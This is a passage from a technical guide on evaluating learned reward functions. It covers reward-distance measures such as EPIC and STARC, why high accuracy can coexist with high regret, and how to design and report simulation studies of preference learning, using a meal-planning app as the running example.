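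*Held-out accuracy* is the share of comparisons not used for fitting in which the learned reward gives the higher score to the option the person chose. Much of its appeal is that it can be computed without knowing the true reward.

*Regret* measures the cost of acting on the learned reward. If $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ obtains, $\pi^*$ is the best available policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the learned reward leads to, then

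$$\text{regret}=J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$$

Dividing regret by the difference between the best and worst possible values of $J$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Since $J$ uses the true reward, a team can calculate regret only in simulations. With real households, the closest substitute is to choose one dinner using each of two fitted rewards and ask people which dinner they prefer.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

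In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing two reward functions directly, without training a system on either. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), has to ignore differences that don't change the best policy, such as doubling every reward. Another such difference is potential shaping, for example giving a robot a bonus for each step towards a door and taking it back for each step away.

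Write $R(s,a,s')$ for the reward when action $a$ takes the robot from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ for the discount on later rewards. EPIC first removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random situations and actions. It then turns the ordinary correlation $\rho$ between the two results into a distance from 0 to 1:

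$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),\,C(R_2)\big)}{2}}$$

The correlation requires a *coverage distribution*, which sets how much each situation and action counts. For one-off choices such as dinners, the first step only subtracts a constant, so EPIC depends on the coverage-weighted correlation between the two lists of rewards.

The household from the chilli and meat example shows how much this can matter. Its old menu contained only meat curries and mild vegetarian dishes. The last four columns give each dinner's share in each of four possible coverage distributions.

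| Dinner | True reward | Learned reward | Old menu | Mostly old menu | Even | Curries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian curry | 3 | 1 | 0% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Meat curry | 2 | 2 | 50% | 45% | 25% | 50% |
| Mild vegetarian dish | 0 | 0 | 50% | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| Mild meat dish | −1 | 1 | 0% | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| **Correlation** | | | 1 | 0.83 | 0.45 | −1 |
| **EPIC distance** | | | 0 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1 |

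Under EPIC, the same two rewards are identical when compared on the old menu and exact opposites when compared on the curries. Strictly, the coverage distribution should include every option, but giving the missing dinners a tiny share of it would hardly change these results.

Gleave and colleagues found a similar case in a simulated maze. They built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 with coverage from an expert's routes and 0.017 with coverage from random movement. A mixture of the two included the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. But they designed Mirage to break such measures. For the four rewards they learned from data,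 the distance changed by less than a factor of two across the same three kinds of coverage, and their order stayed the same.

They also prove an upper bound on regret that is proportional to the EPIC distance and to a number $K$, the largest ratio of how often the best policy for either reward meets something to how often the coverage distribution includes it. On the old menu, $K$ is infinite because the household's favourite is missing, so a distance of zero guarantees nothing. Uniform coverage lowers $K$ to 4, but the bound on the loss is then over 60 points, and the largest possible loss is only 4. A small distance is reassuring but rarely gives a useful guarantee.

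Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances with stronger guarantees. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

The function $c$ removes shaping and any other difference that can't affect behaviour in the environment at hand, $n$ measures the size of the result so that dividing by it removes differences of scale, and $m$ is a distance such as the Euclidean one. One possible choice of $c$ is

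$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is the situation that actually follows from $a$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total future reward that some fixed policy $\pi$ can expect from $s$. For the four dinners, with $\pi$ choosing at random, $c$ subtracts the plain average, and the Euclidean STARC distance is 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a fixed environment, a STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from both above and below. This worst case covers any switch between policies that the learned reward doesn't count as a loss. In the example, the learned reward scores the vegetarian curry and the mild meat dish equally, so the app could replace the first with the second, and the household would lose 4 points, the full range. If the app instead orders the highest-scoring dinner, the household loses only 1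 point.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, a Euclidean STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But estimating the distance from samples can inflate it. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9, though their true distance is zero, while the estimate for a reward opposite to the true one was 1.7. A team should therefore estimate the distance between two fits to random halves of the same data and treat that as the noise level.

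Neither measure requires the true reward, so the team can calculate the distance between the rewards fitted under two mixes or from two generators. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when several methods arrive at similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. That argument is weak if all the methods learned from one generator's sets of candidate goals, since the same omissions may affect them all.

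### Why an accurate reward can still choose badly

The feeding robot's reward model looked accurate because the held-out comparisons contained few of the contrasts that mattered. But even on a fair test, a model can have both high accuracy and high regret, because accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, while regret depends on which option it ranks highest.

Suppose there are 100 dinners, and the learned reward ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It misorders 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its accuracy is 98% and its rank correlation with the truth 0.94. But an app that orders the top-scoring dinner will order the worst one, so its regret is as high as possible.

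An app that optimises less serves the worst dinner less often. With best-of-$N$ sampling, it serves that dinner 15% of the time when it samples 16 random dinners and 87% of the time when it samples 200. A team that reports regret therefore has to say how hard the system will optimise.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze how different scoring errors affect policy gradient, the usual family of training algorithms for RLHF. An error on an answer that the starting policy almost never gives has little effect if training is short. Their guarantee applies only when the answer's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that lowers an already low score is usually harmless, unless the answer was one of the best. Scoring a bad answer above the best one can lead the system to prefer the bad answer.

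Some errors in the reward even help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy starts out producing the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the true reward first makes the mediocre answer even more common and then stalls. Training on a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 leads directly to the best answer. The theory covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, but it explains why counting every wrong pair equally is a poor way to predict the result of training.

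Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with 13 different reward models each. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that forgives a wrong ranking when the rejected answers score below the policy's average. The new version usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. (They also report "regret", by which they mean the improvement lost by picking the wrong reward model.)

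Razin and colleagues identify another reason for the weak link. A reward can rank every answer correctly but give the policy's likely answers almost the same score, which leaves policy gradient with little to follow. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is across the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. In their experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model with artificially low variance improved the language model more slowly than models with on-policy accuracies between 59% and 66%. But slow training isn't a distorted preference. With best-of-$N$ sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close its scores are.

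### Training a fresh system on the finished reward

In many projects, the system that produces the candidates learns at the same time as the reward. It may behave well even if the final reward is a poor description of what people want, because training on earlier versions of the reward stopped it from making certain mistakes. To run the retraining test, researchers freeze the final reward and train a new system on it from scratch.

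Gleave and colleagues found a large difference in their maze. The agents produced alongside two rewards learned from demonstrations scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Fresh agents trained on the same finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this failure in its own right in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. A simulated human compared pairs of short clips, and a *sampler* agent trained on the learned reward produced the next clips. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's training varied, from one million to eight million time steps in the settings they examined most closely. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each.

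When the samplers practised for longer, they improved, but the fresh agents did worse. After eight million steps of practice, most of the clips showed good running, while one million steps gave clips of every quality. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model fitted good running too closely and had little information about the stages between bad running and good. A fresh agent needs that information because it starts out running badly. If they are right, this is another case of a skewed generator, with the skew arising because the generator had become good at the task.

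The effect varies with the environment and the design of the reward model. In a small gridworld, extra practice for the sampler didn't noticeably harm the fresh agents. In another gridworld, with two connected rooms, some fresh agents did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse when the reward model was a single network. When it was the average of five networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well either way, so watching them wouldn't have revealed the difference.

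Later evidence is limited and mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) includes the same kind of test on simulated walking robots. On a two-legged walker, fresh agents usually did slightly worse than the agents trained alongside the reward. On a four-legged one, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the reward-learning method and the amount of feedback. The test varied how much feedback the learner got, not how much the sampler was trained, so it isn't a replication of the main HalfCheetah result.

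To run this test on the meal-planning app, the team would train fresh copies of the original language model on the frozen learned reward and ask households to compare their dinners with those of the current app. They would need more than one copy because results can vary a lot between runs. They should also check how high each copy scores on the learned reward. If a copy scores high but people dislike its dinners, the reward is wrong. If it scores low, the training failed, and the reward may be fine.

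### Telling bias from noise

Since noise shrinks as the sample grows and bias doesn't, a team can separate them by comparing fits at two sample sizes. If $b$ is the part of the gap between two fits that would remain with unlimited data, and $v$ represents the noise, then roughly

$$\text{gap}^2=b^2+\frac{v}{n}$$

Suppose the rewards fitted under two mixes differ by 0.50 on average (root mean square) with 1,000 comparisons and by 0.36 with 4,000. If the gap were due only to noise, it would have halved to 0.25. Solving the two equations gives $b\approx0.30$, so more than half of the original gap would remain however many comparisons were collected.

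The team can do this with existing data. With 4,000 comparisons, for example, it can fit many random subsets of 1,000 and average the squared gaps. The penalty on large rewards should be negligible at both sizes, because its effect also shrinks as the sample grows and would look like noise.

A gap can also persist because the new data don't contain what the learner needs. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse choices such as a doctor's decision to treat a possible heart attack. The doctor treats when the probability of a heart attack exceeds some threshold, which reveals how the doctor weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed case. For a doctor who always follows the threshold, the number of decisions needed to locate it within $\epsilon$ is proportional to

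$$\frac{1}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If close calls become ten times rarer, the learner needs ten times as many decisions. If every case is clear-cut, no number is enough.

So before a team attributes a persistent gap to the learner or to disagreement between households, it should check that the larger sample contains more of the informative menus. For example, 3,000 extra choices between a popular curry and a dish that everyone dislikes would barely narrow the estimates for anything else.

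| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting changes the ranking, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows | Too few comparisons of the kinds that gained weight | Collect more of those kinds |
| Reweighting changes the ranking, and the gap remains | People disagree, or the learner can't represent their tastes | Fit households separately, then try a more flexible learner |
| Copies of one kind of dinner change the order of the others | The learner is averaging win rates across people who disagree | Refit with the weighted estimator |
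| Reweighting changes nothing, but predictions for a second generator's dinners are much worse than those of a reward trained on them | The first generator left out some contrasts | Run the coverage audit and collect the missing pairs |
| Groups that saw different menus end up with different rewards | The menus changed the people, or only the estimates | Compare raw answers to anchor questions |
| Accuracy is high, but a fresh system earns a high learned reward with dinners that people dislike | The reward is wrong about options that were rare in the comparisons | Have people compare the fresh system's dinners, then refit |
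| A fresh system earns a low learned reward | Training failed, perhaps because the scores are too close together | Check the variance of the scores, then train for longer |

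## Designing a simulation study of reward learning

Researchers choose the true reward functions of simulated humans, so they can calculate regret. They can also collect a million choices overnight and change the set of candidate goals while keeping the simulated humans' preferences the same.

This control also makes simulations easy to get wrong. The researchers decide which goals the simulated humans have, which candidates they see and how they choose. A convenient decision about any of these can produce a good result that wouldn't hold for real people.

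### A human who follows the learner's own rule

In robotics, learners usually assume that a person comparing two short clips of behaviour adds up the rewards in each clip, then chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Simulated humans often follow the same rule, which guarantees that the learner's assumption holds in the simulation.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this rule on real people. They taught participants the reward function of a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually loses 1 or 2 for each move. Participants then compared pairs of three-move clips. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 of the 143 participants.

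The alternative rule compares how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Knox and colleagues call this quantity regret, but we can call it the shortfall, to keep it apart from the regret of acting on a learned reward:

$$\text{shortfall}=V^*(\text{start})-\big[\text{rewards in the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Here $V^*$ is the most reward the van can still collect from a position. Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination and loses 1 point per move. One clip shows two moves towards the destination and another shows two moves away from it. The van loses 2 points in each, so the summing rule predicts a 50–50 split. The shortfalls are 0 and 4, so the other rule predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

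The shortfall rule predicted people's choices better, with an average log-loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summing rule and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 56%, 54% and 50% for a person's actual answer. The gap might be smaller on ordinary clips, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree. The shortfall rule isn't exactly right, since a more flexible rule reached 0.55 by giving the starting position about half as much weight.

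A common way to allow for human error is to add a constant chance of a random answer. When Knox and colleagues added this chance to each rule, the predictions didn't improve at all, so making a simulated human noisier doesn't necessarily make it more realistic.

The choice of clips also mattered. With the first batch, a learner that assumed the summing rule always produced a van that did worse than one moving at random, while a learner that assumed the shortfall rule always produced a nearly optimal one. Both clips in every pair contained the same number of moves before any ending, so adding 2 points to the reward for every move would have raised both totals equally and left the predicted choices unchanged. But it would also have turned a penalty of 1 per move into a gain of 1, making it best to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues used simulated preferences to help work out which clips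 were missing, then collected a second batch. With the larger training sets, both learners did nearly optimally.

People's choice rules can also change with the interface. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the same kind of game and showed some participants each clip's total reward and others its shortfall. Both groups' choices moved towards the rule that matched the number on the screen. Training people to use a rule had a similar effect within the game. When participants moved to a different game, those trained to sum rewards still followed that rule more closely than untrained people did, but training in the shortfall rule had no significant effect. A simulated human fitted to choices made with one interface may therefore be a poor model of people using another.

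When a study has this fault, the learner matches simulated choices almost perfectly but predicts real ones much less well. To fix it, researchers can add a second simulated human whose rule comes from people's choices. The first simulated human is still useful as a control because it satisfies the learner's assumptions, and a learner that fails under those conditions has a more basic problem.

### Results that didn't carry over to people

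Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, tested four learners on each of five rules for how simulated people choose. One simulated person added up weighted attributes, for example, while another wanted each attribute to be close to an ideal level. No learner was best for every rule, so any of several learners could have come out best in a study with only one simulated person, depending on which rule that person followed.

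In simulations with 10 to 100 training choices, an additive model, which fits a separate curve to each attribute, came first for three of the five rules. But it had the worst average fit on 822 people's real choices between energy policies. That comparison is rough, because each person supplied only 10 choices for training and six for testing, and the simplest learner produced no valid score for 78% of people. Still, the additive model's success in simulation didn't make it a good choice for real data.

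The simulated people may also have had an unintended habit. Cao and colleagues use a coefficient $\alpha$ that is meant to make choices more consistent. If $\Delta$ is the advantage of the left option, the printed formula is

$$P(\text{left})=\frac{\alpha e^{\Delta}}{1+\alpha e^{\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta+\log\alpha)$$

With $\alpha=10$, the value in two of the three experiments, a simulated person would choose the left of two identical options 91% of the time. If the code follows this formula, the coefficient controls a preference for the left side of the screen, and some of the differences between learners may be due to how well they handle this preference.

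A few quick tests would catch an error like this. A simulated human should choose each of two identical options half the time, and swapping the options should swap the probabilities. If the simulated human follows the Bradley–Terry model, it should choose an option whose reward is 1 higher about 73% of the time. Researchers who want a bias towards one side can add one and report it.

### Comparing simulated humans with real players

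Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds. They compared eight human models with real players:

| Human model | Typical probability given to a real player's action | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 10 minutes |
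|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 0.0005% | 96% | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of players (three versions) | 12–15% | 13–18% | 30–41% |
| Imitation plus planning (three versions) | 11–14% | 40–44% | 66–75% |
| Real players | | 42% | 80% |

PPO and AlphaZero are reinforcement learning algorithms. The probabilities are for people building alone, converted from the log-losses in the paper. The two reward-maximising models built much too fast and predicted people's next actions very poorly. The imitation models predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but the building speed much more realistic. A team that checked only the predictions would have picked a simulated human that builds half as much in ten minutes as a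 real one.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. Testing each assistant only with the model it was trained with wouldn't have shown whether it could help anyone else. The assistants trained with the imitation-plus-planning models generally did best, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst.

The main experiments used an assistant trained with one of the imitation-plus-planning models of a human. The assistant reduced the simulated human's building actions from 245 to 179 per house. In a trial, 16 people each built a house once for practice, then again under each of four conditions, in varied order. The assistant significantly reduced the number of building actions compared with working alone. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human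 expert and 4.0 for the expert. The trial is good evidence that the chosen assistant helps people, but it didn't include assistants trained with the other seven human models, so it can't confirm that the simulation ranked the assistants correctly.

### Language models as stand-in raters

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest simulating conversations by prompting a language model to act as a person with a given task, perhaps after training it further on real chats. Another language model would judge whether the assistant completed the task. Several of the experiments described earlier use language models as users or raters.

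An overall agreement rate is little help in judging whether a stand-in rater can safely replace people. Suppose the stand-in agrees with people on 78% of comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues' judge did for survival values, and people prefer the new system 60% of the time. If the stand-in's errors are random, it will prefer the new system 56% of the time. That figure will be 38% if all its errors favour the old system and 82% if they all favour the new one. The stand-in could therefore reverse the result, and collecting more of its ratings wouldn't correct this.

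Language models are especially risky stand-ins for human raters when another language model generates the candidates, because the two may be biased towards the same values. Human raters also respond to the situation in which they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train a system.

A team can check the stand-in by having people answer a random sample of the same comparisons, then calculating agreement separately for each kind of candidate and each group of people. If agreement is 95% on mild dinners and 60% on spicy ones, the stand-in is unsuitable for studying a menu with too few spicy dinners. Using a different model for the stand-in than the one that wrote the candidates is also worthwhile, though it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

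### Goals from the learner's own generator

Suppose researchers ask a language model for 100 goals to give to their simulated humans, then use the same model to generate the learner's list of candidate goals. The true goal will nearly always be on the learner's list, and how often the model proposes each goal will be an accurate prior.

The earlier example with goals A and B illustrates how this can change which learner wins. The language model proposes A 90% of the time, and the person takes the observed action with probability 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B, and otherwise does something else. One learner uses the proposal counts as its prior, and the other gives the two goals equal priors. Their accuracy is:

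| Learner | Goals from the same model (90% A) | Goals equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Uses proposal counts | 90% | 50% |
| Uses equal priors | 78% | 70% |

The learner that uses proposal counts guesses A whatever the person does. It looks better in the first study because most of the simulated people want A. Reporting accuracy separately for each goal would show this, since the learner is always right about people who want A and always wrong about people who want B.

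It is a warning sign if the true goal is on the learner's list in almost every run. The remedy is to get some of the goals from another source, ideally people. Laidlaw and colleagues used houses from an earlier study in which participants could build whatever they liked, and scaled down some that were too large. They kept separate sets of houses for training and testing, so the assistant had to help with houses it had never seen.

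If there aren't enough human goals, researchers can fit a generator to the ones they have. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games, such as throwing balls into a bin from a certain spot, and translated them by hand into short programs that can score a player's actions. The generator then worked as follows:

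1. The researchers described every game by 89 features, including its length, whether it contained redundant conditions and how well its parts fitted together.
2. They made many damaged copies of the human games by randomly regrowing parts of the programs.
3. They fitted a score that was high for the human games and low for the damaged ones.
4. An evolutionary search repeatedly altered games and kept the highest-scoring one of each kind.

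A hundred people then rated human and generated games without knowing which was which. Generated games of the same kinds as the human examples did not differ significantly from human games on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed. Raters found generated games of kinds that nobody had invented less human-like and harder to understand. The generator is therefore more reliable for producing more goals of known kinds than for inventing new kinds.

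A set of plausible goals can still have the wrong frequencies, because the search keeps one game of each kind and so gives a popular kind no more weight than a rare one. Researchers who want a realistic mix have to reweight the generated goals using the human examples. But even 98 games leave out some structures. Half of the 126 structures that Davidson and colleagues counted in the programs appeared only once, and these made up about 12% of all uses. By the Good–Turing estimate described earlier, about 12% of the structures in further games would be new.

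### Uniform goals and easy goals

Drawing goals uniformly can make the learner's job much too easy, even though it seems neutral. Cao and colleagues drew the weight on each attribute uniformly between 0 and 1, so the simulated people who added up weighted attributes all wanted more of everything. With four attributes, a program that simply adds them up, without seeing any choices, would match such a person's true ranking on roughly 85% of random pairs, so a learner with 88% accuracy would have learned very little.

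Easy goals have a similar effect on regret. Suppose 90% of simulated households already like what the app would order by default. A learner with an average regret of 0.05 looks excellent, but its average is 0.5 among the households that needed it to learn their preferences. The median can hide even more of this regret, as it did in Freedman and colleagues' choice-set experiment.

The simplest check is to run a baseline that learns nothing. If the baseline does nearly as well as the learner, the goals are too easy. Researchers can then report results separately for the goals on which the baseline fails, and make sure there are enough of them.

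### Testing on the same candidates

Suppose a study has 5,000 comparisons among 100 dinners and holds out a random fifth for testing. On average, each dinner appears in 80 training comparisons. A learner that memorises a separate score for every dinner can do well on the test, even though those scores give no information about a new dinner.

If accuracy falls sharply on dinners the learner hasn't seen, the original test was too easy. In a simulation, researchers can easily fix this by generating new dinners and asking the simulated humans about them. With real choices, they need to split the data by dinner. If they reserve 20 of the 100 dinners for testing and every pair is equally common, only about 4% of the comparisons will be between two reserved dinners, so they should plan the split before collecting any data.

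Using the same pairs of clips for training and testing matters less when the learner can't memorise much. Knox and colleagues' 1,812 preferences cover only 1,245 different pairs, so some pairs were probably in both sets. But each rule they compared had only one number to fit, the scale of the rewards.

### A study with 24 cells

A study of the meal-planning app could avoid these faults by varying four things in every possible combination:

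| Part of the study | Versions |
|---|---|
| Goals | 100 from people; 100 from the app's language model |
| Candidates | Mostly mild, as the language model suggests; balanced; mostly hot |
| Simulated human | Bradley–Terry; a rule fitted to people's choices |
| Learner | The app's straight line; a curve |

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 cells. The researchers should use the same goals in all cells that share a goal source, so that a difference between menus can't come from one menu having easier households.

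All three menus should contain the same dinners and differ only in how often each appears. If the mostly mild menu had no hot food at all, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of coverage. They should test the effect of missing contrasts separately, by removing one contrast at a time.

To fit the second human's rule, the researchers can use Knox and colleagues' method. The researchers give about 100 real people a card that describes an imaginary household's tastes in points, and pay them a bonus for choosing well for that household. Participants use the app's real screen, since the interface can affect how they choose. The researchers then fit a choice rule to most of the participants' choices and check it on the rest. The fitted rule captures how people overlook or misjudge dinners, although people may choose differently when the tastes are their own.

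Every cell uses the same test, a set of new dinners drawn from the reference distribution, in which all heat levels are equally common. Before they see any results, the researchers should also write down the smallest difference in regret that would matter.

Two sets of cells serve as controls. In the *well-specified control*, the human follows the Bradley–Terry model and the learner fits a curve that can represent every goal in the study. The error should shrink towards zero with all three menus. If it doesn't, there is probably a bug, or the regularisation is too strong. In the *balanced control*, the researchers also run every combination of goals, human and learner with the balanced menu, then compare each skewed cell with the balanced cell that differs only in its menu.

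### What the straight line would do

It helps to calculate a few cells by hand before running anything. As an illustration, suppose there are only three kinds of dinner. In the mostly mild menu, 45% of dinners are mild, 45% are medium and 10% are hot. The mostly hot menu is the reverse. The human follows the Bradley–Terry model, the learner fits a straight line, and the data are unlimited. The table gives the dinner the app would order, with the regret in brackets:

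| Rewards for mild, medium, hot | Mostly mild menu | Balanced menu | Mostly hot menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Mild (0) | Mild (0) | Mild (0) |
| 0, 1, 2 | Hot (0) | Hot (0) | Hot (0) |
| 0, 2, 0 | Hot (2) | Mild or hot, by chance (2) | Mild (2) |
| 1, 2, 0 | Hot (2) | Mild (1) | Mild (1) |
| 0, 2, 1 | Hot (1) | Hot (1) | Mild (2) |

For the third household, the two skewed menus lead the app to place opposite orders, but regret is 2 with every menu. If the researchers reported only regret, the menu would appear to make no difference. They therefore need to report what the app ordered as well as how much reward it lost.

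If the five households are equally common, average regret is 1.0 with either skewed menu and 0.8 with the balanced one. The skew adds only 0.2 on average, but the whole increase comes from one household in five, whose regret rises by 1.0. If 90% of the goals are of the first two types, as they might be if the language model wrote them, and the other three types share the rest equally, the average increase falls to about 0.03. With a curve, the system would order the right dinner for all five households, whichever menu was used.

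The balanced menu isn't always the best one. The attention-limited household described earlier would prefer dinner A on reflection, but with the curve, A comes first only if dinner C makes up less than a seventh of the candidates. An even mix of the three dinners puts B first. So the researchers have to compare every cell with the true reward as well as with its balanced counterpart.

### Sample sizes and random seeds

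In a simulation, researchers can remove sampling noise because they know the exact probability of every choice. They can fit the learner to those probabilities for every pair of dinners instead of to a sample of taps. With 60 dinners, there are only 1,770 pairs. If the penalty is negligible and the fitting has converged, the remaining error is bias. This method produces the unlimited-data results in the table.

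They should then repeat the study with 250, 1,000 and 4,000 choices per household to find out how a real app might perform. The fourth household in the table, with the mostly mild menu, has a fitted slope of only 0.083 toward hot food. The standard error is about 0.11 with 250 choices, 0.05 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 4,000. The app would order mild food by luck in about 22% of runs with 250 choices, 6% with 1,000 and almost none with 4,000. Average regret would therefore rise from 1.78 to 1.94 to 2.00 as the data accumulate. Noise alone can't cause this rise, but a study with only 250 choices per household would miss it.

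Regret can also stay constant and then jump when the top-ranked dinner changes. To separate bias from noise, it is better to track the error in the predicted choice probabilities or one of the distances between reward functions described earlier.

A random seed fixes the chance events in a run, such as which pairs appear, which dinner the simulated human taps and where training starts. Five seeds per goal are enough for a rough estimate of how much the results vary. Beyond that, extra goals usually help more than extra seeds. If regret has a standard deviation of 0.5 between goals and 0.2 between seeds, 500 runs split into 100 goals with five seeds each give the average a standard error of about 0.05, while five goals with 100 seeds each give 0.22.

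If 3% of all goals cause a serious failure, a hundred goals also have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With three sample sizes and five seeds, the study needs 36,000 fits, which take ten hours on one processor at a second each. If the learner is a large neural network, the researchers may have to cut the sample sizes before they cut the goals.

### Reporting each goal and the worst case

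The main result should be a plot with one point for each goal, showing regret with the skewed menu against regret with the balanced one. Opposite errors then appear on opposite sides of the diagonal, whereas averaging across goals would cancel them, as it can with the random choice-set mismatches that Freedman and colleagues studied.

For each cell, the researchers should report the average regret, the share of goals harmed by more than the threshold they set in advance, and the regret of the worst 5% of goals. They should also describe the single worst goal, since it may reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. But the worst of 100 results is partly due to chance, so they should run that goal again with new seeds before publishing its regret.

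Margins of error should come from resampling whole goals, with all their seeds together, just as a company with real data resamples whole households.

| Result | What the researchers could claim |
|---|---|
| The well-specified control has an error even with exact probabilities | Nothing yet, because the code or the penalty needs fixing |
| The skewed and balanced menus differ with 250 choices but not with exact probabilities | For these goals, humans and learners, skew costs only precision |
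| The difference remains for the line but not for the curve | The line's limited shape makes it sensitive to skew, and a curve solves the problem here |
| The difference remains for the curve, but only with the fitted human | The learner's assumption about how people choose makes the menu matter |
| The difference is large for people's goals and small for the language model's | A study that used only the language model's goals would have understated the problem |
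| The balanced menu is as bad as the skewed ones | Balancing the menu isn't enough to solve the problem |
| No cell has a difference | Skew of this size has no effect larger than the margin of error under these conditions |

The researchers need a trial with people to find out how often real households are harmed, because none of these results would show that. The simulation can make the trial cheaper by identifying the two or three cells with the largest differences to concentrate on.

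The study also fits each household separately. A company that pools its users' choices would need to add the mix of households as a fifth factor, because when households disagree, the ranking can depend on the menu even with a flexible learner, as with the descriptions of Paris.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Where did the simulated humans' goals come from, and did the same model supply the learner's hypotheses?
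2. How often was the true goal on the learner's list, and how often would it be for goals written by people?
3. Does at least one simulated human follow a rule that the learner doesn't assume, and did the researchers compare it with real choices?
4. Does each simulated human pass the simple tests, such as choosing evenly between identical options?
5. If a language model stands in for people, how well does it agree with them on each kind of candidate?
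6. How well does a baseline that learns nothing perform, and how many goals does it fail on?
7. Are the test candidates new, and did the researchers choose the reference distribution before seeing the results?
8. Do the menus differ only in frequency, or are some contrasts missing from one of them?
9. Does the error disappear in the well-specified control?
10. Does every skewed cell have a matching balanced cell?
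11. Do the results include more than one sample size, or a fit to exact probabilities?
12. Do the margins of error treat goals, rather than runs, as the independent units?
13. Can a reader find the result for each goal, including the worst one and what the system did in that case?
14. Do the paper's conclusions stay within the goals, candidates, humans and learners that it tested?
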